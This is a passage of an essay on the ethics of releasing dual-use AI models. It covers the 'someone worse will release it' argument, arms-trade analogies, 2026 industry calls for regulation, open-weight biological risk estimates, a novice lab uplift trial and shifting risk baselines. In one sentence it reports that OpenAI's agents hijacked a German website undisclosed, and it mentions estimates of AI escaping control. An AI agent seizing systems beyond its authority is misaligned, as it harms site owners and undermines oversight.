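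Wisor rejects absolute deontology and absolute consequentialism, either of which would remove the problem. An absolute deontologist holds that some acts are wrong whatever other people would do in one's place. But if George's refusal led to a new weapon that killed hundreds of millions of people, it is hard to believe that this should have no weight in his decision. For an absolute consequentialist, an act is unobjectionable if it has the best available outcome. Suppose that a commander can lead a massacre of 1,000 innocent villagers, and that if he refuses, his deputy will kill the same 1,000 and also break one other person's finger. It is absurd to say that the commander must lead the massacre to save a finger.

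Wisor himself thinks the act becomes easier to justify as the difference in consequences grows, and can even become obligatory. He makes an exception for the most terrible acts, which nobody can be obliged to do. He doesn't say how large the difference must be.

On this view, an act can be justified and still be objectionable. Someone who fights off an attacker does nothing objectionable, because the attacker gave up the right not to be hurt. The people George's weapons might kill still have that right, so the reason against making the weapons remains even when other reasons outweigh it.

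A company that needs to argue that someone worse will release a similar model anyway is conceding that its own release would be wrong if that rival did not exist. If the benefits to defenders and ordinary users were enough to justify the release, the company would not need the argument.

### Four demands on whoever goes ahead

Because the act remains objectionable, Wisor thinks that the person who does it takes on extra duties.

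The first is integrity, which he understands as faithfulness to all of one's serious commitments, including George's commitment to feeding his family. George can keep his integrity if he takes the job reluctantly, but not if he keeps accepting promotions and bonuses for his productivity and then moves to a laboratory that makes worse weapons. Similarly, an oil company might stay in one or two countries with brutal governments for the sake of the people there and keep its integrity, but not if it signs contracts with every such government and always says that some unnamed competitor would be worse. Because a person or company of integrity will sometimes refuse, we should be suspicious of a developer that has cited its rivals at every release and never withheld a model.

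The second duty is to acknowledge the wrong publicly. George should tell his friends that he would rather not develop weapons, which gives them a standard for judging what he does next. For a developer, this would mean saying which harms it expects from a release and that it would prefer that nobody released such a model. A launch announcement that presents the model as simply good news doesn't fulfill this duty.

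Third, the agent must work for regulation of its own conduct and everyone else's. George should work slowly, and a developer should release with the best safeguards it can build, but both should also try to change the rules so that fewer people face the same choice. If the law banned the laboratory's research, George would not have to wonder who might replace him. Wisor accepts voluntary industry standards as a start, because they may later become enforceable. He also suggests that willing countries could agree on rules and penalise countries that don't join, or that one country with a large market could impose its rules on foreign companies that want to trade there.

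The last duty of an agent who goes ahead is to bear a considerable share of the cost of compensating the victims, even if a rival would have harmed more people. George might give part of his salary to charities that help survivors of war.

Those who refuse also have duties. A company that withdraws, as Talisman did, should say why and may owe some compensation to the people it leaves with a worse operator. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous could warn the people a rival's model would endanger and help them prepare.

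### Whether one release prevents another

One developer's model release usually doesn't prevent another's, whereas Talisman's stake could have only one owner and George's post can have only one holder. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that in September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon before the month ended.

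Wisor sets aside cases in which harms add up. If each arms dealer who sells to a war zone puts more weapons into it, a dealer cannot say that his sale replaced someone else's. A second capable model can add harm in much the same way. An attacker can use it for the steps that the first model refuses, or switch to it after losing an account on the first. Access to the second model can also leak, just as it can with the first.

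The argument fits some AI decisions better. If a police force will license only one model for breaking into suspects' phones, a careful supplier that wins the contract keeps out a careless one. The argument also fits a researcher considering a job at an AI company, since only one person can fill the post. But although this reasoning justifies taking the job, it does not justify the company's next release.

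A release can also reduce harm without preventing a rival's release, if it draws people away from a less guarded model. This is most plausible for casual misuse. Many of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in January 2026 probably did so because it was available right under the photograph, and would not have looked for a specialised tool. If X had offered an image generator that refused such edits, it might have prevented a good deal of abuse, even with worse generators easy to find. Determined attackers are the least likely to be drawn away, because they want weak safeguards.

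### How likely the rival's release has to be

Suppose a developer's release would cause 60 units of harm, a rival's would cause 100, and the developer's release would certainly prevent the rival's. If the developer withholds its model, the expected harm is 100 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival then releases its own. Releasing therefore reduces expected harm only if *p* is above 60 per cent. The calculation changes if the developer's release might not prevent the rival's.

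| Effect on the rival's release | Expected harm if the developer releases | Release reduces expected harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents it | 60 | *p* is above 60% |
| Draws away some of its misuse, so that both models together cause 80 | 60 + 20*p* | *p* is above 75% |
| None | 60 + 100*p* | Never |

In the last row, the developer's release adds 60 units whether or not the rival releases, so even if the rival is certain to release, that cannot justify the developer's release.

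A restricted release may also be a better alternative to a general one. Suppose that giving the model only to vetted defenders causes 10 units of harm through leaks and mistakes. It does not stop the rival, but it lets defenders reduce the harm from the rival's release to 70 units. If the rival releases its model with probability *p*, expected harm is 10 + 70*p*. A general release that caused 60 units of harm and was certain to block the rival would cause less expected harm only if *p* were above about 71 per cent.

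Wisor thinks uncertainty should reduce the weight of the argument without removing it. He imagines the United States considering whether to end its support for an abusive government, when it sees a 40 per cent chance that another backer will step in and let promising peace talks collapse. He would still give that chance some weight, because the collapse could mean decades of fighting. By the arithmetic above, a 40 per cent chance is enough only if the rival's act would do more than two and a half times as much harm. Wisor would presumably ask for more than that, since he requires the consequences to be much worse.

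Developers are poorly placed to estimate *p*, the probability that someone worse will release the model anyway. OpenAI could not tell how close others were to replicating GPT-2, and a rival may decide against release, as Connor Leahy did with his GPT-2 replication. The estimate also needs a date, because a rival who is two years behind does not justify a release today. A developer that wants to release has a motive to believe that a rival probably will too.

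Britain's debate over abolishing its slave trade shows why such claims need checking. Opponents of abolition said that other nations would take over the trade. According to Wisor, Prime Minister William Pitt replied that they would not, because France was busy with a rebellion in its Caribbean colony and the others lacked the capital. He also asked how the evil would ever end if every nation waited for the others.

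### The same defence in the arms trade

Governments that sell weapons to oppressive regimes often say that the buyer could get them elsewhere. In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on peaceful protesters, and the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that the origin of the gas hardly mattered because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. It requires less than the argument George's colleague makes, because the other supplier need only be as bad, not worse.

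Christensen replies that such sales often leave the victims worse off, partly because another seller in the market can push prices down, so the regime can afford more weapons. He also thinks a seller should presume that a sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise, since buyers usually choose a supplier for its quality or price.

That presumption applies well to AI. The espionage group that chose Claude Code over open-weight models presumably had such a reason. Price matters less to a fraudster who needs a few letters than to an attacker who wants to search millions of lines of code, for whom the cost of running a model adds up.

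Christensen also criticises the open licences that Britain sometimes grants to arms exporters, which set no limit on quantity and require no record of value. A government that does not know how many weapons it has let companies export cannot claim to know that those exports make no difference. The developer of an open-weight model has a similar problem, because it cannot track what people do with the copies.

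Another reply, from the debate over arms sales, works less well for AI. In 2019 the Trump administration objected to a vote by lawmakers to halt weapons deliveries to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, arguing that others would sell the arms instead. Yousif answers in *‘If we don’t sell them arms, someone else will’ is a myth* that changing suppliers has considerable financial, tactical and strategic drawbacks for a country. Someone who misuses a chatbot can often switch to another in minutes. Where a comparable model is available, the claim that misusers will go elsewhere is therefore more credible for AI than for fighter jets.

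Christensen's main reply is that offering weapons to a regime does a different kind of harm, which he calls an expressed harm. When a government makes such an offer, the regime's victims can reasonably conclude that their interests count for little, and that is an injury in itself. This can happen even if the seller cares about them, because they cannot see the seller's intentions. One country's sale may replace another's, but several countries can make offers or send invitations to arms fairs at the same time, and each one adds an insult.

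For most misuse of AI this reply is weak, because a company that offers a model to the general public is not offering it to criminals in particular, and most victims of fraud never learn which model the fraudster used. The reply is stronger when a company advertises the harmful function. If xAI marketed Grok's "spicy mode" as Virginia alleges, a woman whose photograph users altered could reasonably take the marketing as a sign that the company cared little about her. It would be no less insulting if a competitor offered a similar feature.

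Christensen distinguishes sellers who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference from sellers who would sell anyway. The second kind cannot honestly appeal to the inconsequence argument, because it played no part in their decision. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart. One of the few convincing signs of the first kind he can think of is that the seller shares its profits with the victims, as Britain could have done by giving proceeds from the tear gas to Hong Kong's democracy movement.

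A developer could show that its argument is sincere by committing in advance to withhold a model if its rivals withhold theirs. Some developers' safety policies contain clauses that relax safeguards when competitors do, but a developer that releases a model only because of its rivals should be just as willing to promise to match their restraint.

### Developers' calls for regulation in 2026

The easiest of Wisor's four demands for outsiders to check is that a developer work for regulation. In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures at the launch, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the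 tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a pause. They explained that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all held back but anyone who holds back alone loses. This resembles the worse-actor argument but justifies less, because the loss of customers and influence falls on the company that slows down alone. The worse-actor argument works only if holding back leaves the victims worse off, and they may be better off with one fewer company racing.

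The letter's supporters have a reasonable case for its modesty. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that companies and governments must lay the groundwork for coordination before they need it, or they will either be unable to coordinate or do so by much worse means. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the letter, rejects the suspicion that signatories want to capture regulators or advertise their products, and believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere.

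But sincere signatories can still ask for very little. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape it. The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that an OpenAI researcher did not know what form the tools should take, a Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that the companies first design the mechanisms voluntarily. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a signatory who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. The letter publicly acknowledges a danger, which is part of what Wisor asks for, but it does not commit anyone to anything.

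OpenAI went further on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned, including common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting rules. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills. This was a considerable change from March 2025, when Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described the leading companies as moving from asking for regulation to seeking policies for growth and for beating China.

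OpenAI announced its support for the four Californian bills after the legislature had already passed them, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it had previously lobbied against some of them. The governor signed two the same day. One sets up a way to designate independent assessors but does not require developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). The other requires auditors to register from 2029. Diario TI adds that OpenAI did not name any federal bill.

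The bill that best meets Wisor's demand would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous orders. Screening would make biological misuse harder whichever model the attacker used, even one from a developer that ignored every rule about AI.

The national rules might miss the worse actors. Lehane wants them to cover only the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, and does not want them to become a policy on open weights. Yet he predicts that models developed around the world, including open ones, will approach today's frontier and become widely available. A rule for any model above a fixed level of capability would cover a careless American developer who reached that level a year later, but a rule for only the most capable models at any given time would not, and OpenAI could go on citing that developer as a reason to release. Neither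 rule would cover foreign developers unless other countries adopted something similar, which Lehane says OpenAI will work towards.

Sceptics doubt that the companies need rules in order to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a post by Sacks, the chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, replying to an essay by Amodei that Altman had endorsed. "You guys are the frontier," he told them. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly, that nobody at the frontier is waiting to take their place, and that they can simply agree not to build what they fear.

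Sacks is largely right about short delays, since both companies had recently slowed down without waiting for anyone. TechRadar notes that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Sacks's argument is weaker for long delays, because the best Chinese open-weight models were probably only months behind on cyber tasks. A less careful developer might well catch up with a company that held back for a year. The worse-actor argument therefore gives the two leading companies little excuse to refuse a delay of a few weeks, though rather more to refuse an indefinite one.

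Other critics question the companies' motives. Vice President JD Vance said that their requests came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse", and NDTV reports that critics close to the White House suspect the rules would protect the leading companies and raise costs for smaller ones. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. It also reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website and had not disclosed it. That is hard to reconcile with Lehane's call for prompt notice to the owners of affected systems.

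A company can be right to ask for a rule that benefits it, so these motives do not settle whether the rules are good. It matters more whether the rules would bind the company that proposes them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to his comparison between outside evaluators at Anthropic and bank regulators. Bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. By this test, OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is better than Amodei's proposal for monitoring, if OpenAI keeps supporting the rules once a bill contains penalties.

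The companies have at least kept asking for regulation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. Compensation for people harmed by misuse has had much less attention. Lehane's list of federal requirements leaves it out, and Sacks warned the companies against seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from defective products. His warning deserves to be taken seriously whatever his motives, because a lawsuit may be a victim's only way to get compensation from the developer. A developer that defends its release by pointing to a worse developer should support rules that preserve the right to sue.

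## Harms too large or too permanent for harm reduction

A court can order a developer to repay fraud victims, but no company could compensate the families of several million people killed in an epidemic. Harm reduction has a similar limit because it relies on correcting mistakes. Officials who open a needle exchange can count infections and overdoses, compare them with those elsewhere, and change or close the programme if it does more harm than good. A developer who releases a dual-use model and promises to improve the safeguards later also relies on having the chance to learn from mistakes.

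Harm reduction and staged release work only if the harms are frequent enough to observe, small enough to survive and reversible enough to correct. Frequency matters because the probability of rare events is hard to estimate from experience. Suppose one expert thinks a release creates a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 1 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99 per cent likely if the first expert is right and about 90 per cent likely if the second is, so ten such years would hardly help anyone decide between the two estimates.

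### Fraud, infrastructure and epidemics

| Is the harm... | Fraud | Attacks on infrastructure | A deliberately caused epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| frequent enough to observe? | Yes | Small attacks are, large ones are not | No |
| small enough to survive? | Yes, for society | Usually, unless many systems fail together | Not for possibly millions of people |
| reversible enough to correct? | Partly, since money can be repaid | Mostly, apart from deaths | No |

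Harm reduction is best suited to fraud because developers can replace safeguards that fail, even though some victims never recover their savings and nobody keeps a good register of AI misuse. If a developer adds a filter and banks see fewer scams of a certain type the next month, the filter may be working. If criminals get around it, the developer can try another.

Harm reduction is only partly suited to attacks on infrastructure. During the PHP disclosure, Cloudflare could watch exploit attempts and adjust its protective rules. But defenders can't learn much about the danger of a large attack from frequent small ones, because an attacker who gets into several power companies may stay quiet until it can disable them all at once. Engineers can restore the power afterwards, but any deaths caused by the outage are permanent.

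A deliberately caused epidemic fails all three conditions, since the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Failed attempts or suspicious requests might give some warning. *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of prohibited use that could have supported biological weapons research, and banned the accounts. The users were researchers outside the United States. A biologist quoted in the article warns that malicious research and ordinary science often use very similar methods, so even these cases are hard to interpret. The developer of an open-weight model would not have seen them.

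### When the release is permanent too

Open weights make the problem worse because the developer can undo neither the harm nor the release, even if later tests show that the model is more dangerous than the developer believed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that after OpenAI published gpt-oss, hundreds of versions appeared with the safeguards removed.

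This permanence can be a reason to wait even when immediate release looks worthwhile. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case publishing the weights does 10 units of good a year, and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 80 units of harm a year. Over ten years, publishing now has an expected value of 10 units (90 minus 80). If the developer first spends a year on tests that establish whether the model is safe, and publishes only if it is, the expected value rises to 81 units, because the developer gives up one year of benefits but avoids ten years of possible harm.

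The argument for delaying release depends on learning something during the delay. For an epidemic, the evidence has to come from experiments, because nobody can wait to see how many attacks succeed. The argument is also weaker if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Even when a release is permanent, the danger may fade if vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on laboratory materials improve.

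### Greenblatt's estimate

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Shortly afterward, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave numerical estimates of the danger of open-weight models with this ability in biology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* compares a world that has such models with one in which only hosted models have the ability and their safeguards work well.

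He estimates about 100,000 additional deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for wider economic damage, he puts the expected cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with releasing the same model as a hosted service, and he doubts they are that large.

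The numbers do not quite match. A 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, and reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33 per cent. The difference may come from worse pandemics or from imitation, since Greenblatt worries that a widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do. In that case, an early warning would itself add to the danger. He calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists.

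A tenfold change in the probability can reverse the conclusion. The table assumes that a pandemic kills 30 million people, that each life is valued at 5 million dollars, and that open weights are worth 50 billion dollars a year more than hosted access. The 50 billion dollar figure is invented.

| Added chance of a pandemic per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected cost per year | Net result of open weights |
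|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | $15 billion | $35 billion gain |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | $150 billion | $100 billion loss |
| 1% | 300,000 | $1.5 trillion | $1.45 trillion loss |

The result changes sign at about 0.03 per cent, and records of past attacks could not be used to tell whether the true figure is above or below that. Mortality statistics would not help much either. A commenter on the post calculated from data for 1900 to 2023 that epidemics kill an average of about 2.4 million people a year, adjusted to today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would raise the average by only about 4 per cent. In most years there would be no extra deaths, because the expected deaths are concentrated in a few terrible years that may never come.

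Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. His main worry is that far more powerful AI systems will escape human control, which he gives roughly a 30 per cent chance. He expects open weights to reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internal workings, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. Lowering that figure by a hundredth of a percentage point would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, which equals the number of deaths he attributes to open weights over eight years.

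But this benefit is even harder to observe than the harm. Nobody knows how much safety research depends on open weights for the most capable models, or how much that research lowers the chance of a takeover. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights might also speed up the development of dangerous systems. He says the benefits would be substantially smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access. He also says release would probably do more harm than good if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks well. He expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly accelerate AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or speed up the invention of new biological weapons.

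He does not campaign for release, which he describes as accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. This restriction matters because the people who would die in an epidemic are mostly not the people who chose to accept the risk, even if everyone later benefits from safer AI.

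Other measures could also remove some of the danger without withholding the weights. Greenblatt guesses that leaving virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, although a determined group could later train the model on that material. He thinks much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability. The US government has since imposed new rules on such orders, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If the rules work well, his estimate for 2025 is too high for the same model today.

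### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that a model significantly helps amateurs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

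For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

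The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

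Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis planned after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the low end would mean that AI hindered people. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent on the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

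That range is wide enough to affect the result of Greenblatt's calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic is 0.1 per cent without AI, and that AI multiplies it by the same factor as success in the trial. A factor of 1.4 would add 0.04 percentage points, just above the break-even point in the earlier example, and a factor of 2.6 would add 0.16. A factor below 1 would reduce the danger. The actual effect could differ because success on a laboratory task is not the same as success in an attack, and because AI could increase the number of people who try.

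Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which a criminal would find difficult. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, and had no experienced partner. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

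Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This weakens the reassuring explanation that the novices failed only because they lacked hands-on skill that text cannot teach. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more generally that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells. However, more accurate advice might not help more novices finish the work, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

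### Anthropic's thresholds for biology and chemistry

Anthropic tests newer models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare, world-leading experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons of this kind.

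In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it said it was hard to be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 but was "near the border". The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from an invented plant disease. Six teams each paired a biologist with an expert in using AI, and two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams with one. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

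However, the model rarely had original ideas, presented over-optimistic plans, and sometimes carried out requests after noticing that they were flawed. In a separate trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, every team's plan had critical gaps. Anthropic nevertheless thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. It restricted advanced biology in the public version, Fable 5, and judged the remaining catastrophic risk low but higher than for any earlier model. It also thought a determined state might have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted model, for example by stealing the weights.

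The September assessment of Mythos 5.1 was slightly more reassuring. Anthropic again treated the model as CB-1, found that it had not reached CB-2, and kept the additional biology restrictions. When it repeated the crop exercise, the specialist teams did marginally better than the others, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert had yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

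These assessments cover recent models but do not show whether the plans would work, because Anthropic did not test the biological designs in a laboratory. They involve a handful of experts, and Anthropic is judging its own product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how much the conclusion depends on exercises with human participants. The threshold's wording also matters. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 previously focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. A model that materially improves expert teams' chances without replacing a specialist might have crossed the earlier threshold.

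The laboratory trial therefore measured hands-on work with outdated models, while the system cards tested newer models mostly without hands-on work. Neither shows how many more people could cause an epidemic with a model available today. Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution and does not mean that it has been found to make amateurs dangerous. Anthropic has since treated Sonnet 5.5 the same way.

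### Choosing without good estimates

When the probabilities are this uncertain, a developer can still choose the option with the highest expected value. This approach counts the benefits, including medicines that a restricted model might have helped to develop, and it counts large harms even when they are unlikely. The main objection is that the answer depends on estimates nobody can check. Two honest developers could agree about every test result, differ tenfold about the chance of an attack, and reach opposite decisions. A developer that wants to publish could choose the lower estimate without ever being proved wrong.

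Another, precautionary approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of publishing the weights is an engineered pandemic, but the worst result of withholding them, if Greenblatt is right about safety research, could be an AI takeover that outside researchers would have prevented. This approach gives no answer until somebody decides which remote possibilities are plausible enough to count, and that requires the estimates of probability it was supposed to avoid.

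A safety margin is a more practical kind of precaution. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that giving novices knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of using it successfully. But there are no reliable estimates of that chance, so they recommend setting the limit lower. The drawback is that legitimate scientists lose access to models that may turn out to have been safe.

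Raman and colleagues also defend a limit that no benefit may override. They write that "intolerable risks are absolute," though they allow benefits to count below that level. The obvious objection is that refusing every chance of catastrophe would rule out almost any capable model, and many other technologies. The limit must therefore allow some risk, and it is hard to explain why benefits can justify a risk just below the limit but not one just above it. An absolute limit could also forbid a release that would prevent a greater disaster.

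These objections are serious against a fixed limit as a complete moral theory, but weaker against it as a rule for companies. A developer deciding whether to publish its own model has a stake in the answer, cannot learn much from the absence of attacks, and cannot take the weights back. A rule agreed in advance will therefore probably lead to fewer terrible mistakes than a new calculation for each release, even if it sometimes blocks a model that should have been published. For fraud, where a developer can observe and correct its mistakes, expected value is a better guide.

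### Limits and tiers

A limit on the yearly probability of a pandemic would require the same unreliable estimate as Greenblatt's calculation. Raman and colleagues instead recommend a limit based on what the model can do. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the limit when it is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than sources such as the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. They would set a firm limit earlier for these weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences are usually slower and more expensive than software patches.

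Judging by the laboratory trial alone, the models of mid-2025 might have stayed below this limit, since AI produced no clear improvement over the internet. It would be much harder to show that Mythos 5 stays below it. But the limit is vague, because Raman and colleagues define "substantially" only as more than detectable. Some of their examples for other risks use "x%" and "y%" where a regulator would need numbers. They want outside parties to help choose those numbers, because companies and the public may tolerate different levels of risk.

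Özcan and colleagues focus more on what should happen on either side of such a line. In their tiered system, most models could still have open weights, and developers would have to meet stricter conditions as capabilities increased. They suggest that only credentialed researchers could download the weights of some high-risk models, much as approved users get access to medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with a model in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

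The two proposals fit together fairly well, since a tiered system needs limits and a limit is more acceptable if useful access remains below it. The verified download is the weakest part because one stolen copy could permanently undo the restriction. The closed environment is therefore much safer for a model that could help cause an epidemic. It would still allow some of the safety research that Greenblatt values, if researchers could retrain the model and examine its internals there.

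Strict limits also concentrate power. If only a few companies and governments hold the most capable models, everyone else depends on their judgement and goodwill. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may become too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without access. The best response is to restrict as little as possible. A developer could leave dangerous virology out of an open model but keep its abilities in languages, medicine and programming, and independent bodies could decide which biologists get fuller access. Power would still be concentrated, but over a much smaller set of capabilities.

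Another objection is that limits protect nobody once someone else releases a similar model, but a limit still helps as long as the models already available lack the ability it covers. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because of its possible use in making weapons, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 did better on general benchmarks and had few restrictions. Özcan and colleagues use this contrast to argue for common standards. The contrast doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure help with biological weapons.

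If an equally dangerous model is already public, withholding another protects far fewer people, and protection has to come mostly from other measures. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, a research organisation, recommends combining limits on access with screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response, because no single safeguard is enough. It also reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight developers have their own reason to support such work and to accept a limit in biology, because, as Özcan and colleagues warn, a single major misuse could turn the public against all open models, including the many that pose no comparable danger.

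## How shifting baselines and self-made inevitability license too much

Suppose the yearly risk from some kind of misuse is 100 units, and developers release fifteen models one after another. Each model raises the risk 5 per cent above its level just before that release.

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Units added | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5.0 | 105.0 |
| 5th | 5% | 6.1 | 127.6 |
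| 10th | 5% | 7.8 | 162.9 |
| 15th | 5% | 9.9 | 207.9 |

If risk starts at 100 units and each of 15 releases raises it by 5 per cent of its current level, the total reaches about 208. The risk has more than doubled, although every developer could truthfully report a small increase. If each release had added 5 per cent of the original level, the total would be 175, so the moving baseline accounts for the other 33 units. The last release adds almost twice as much risk as the first, but both count as 5 per cent increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks.

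Alaga and Chen warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that a series of releases can double the risk without anyone having to decide whether to accept that increase. A company that proposed to double it with one model would presumably meet strong resistance. Raman and colleagues think using existing models as the baseline could easily make the overall risk grow exponentially. They particularly object to judging an open-weight model against the developer's previous one, which they call "bad risk management policy". The earlier model cannot be withdrawn, so the developer can use it to justify every later release.

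If better defences cut the risk by 5 per cent after each of the fifteen releases, the total would not rise but end at about 96 units. A developer that looks only at the increase from its own release, however, cannot tell whether the total is rising.

A harm reduction argument has the same weakness, even though it requires a release to do less harm than the alternatives. In the earlier example, harm would be 145 units with a release and 150 without it, but only 100 in a world without AI. Next year, another developer can make the same comparison using a higher forecast of harm without a release. Each release might be better than withholding that model, while total harm keeps rising because earlier releases raised the forecasts.

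### The defence of marginal risk

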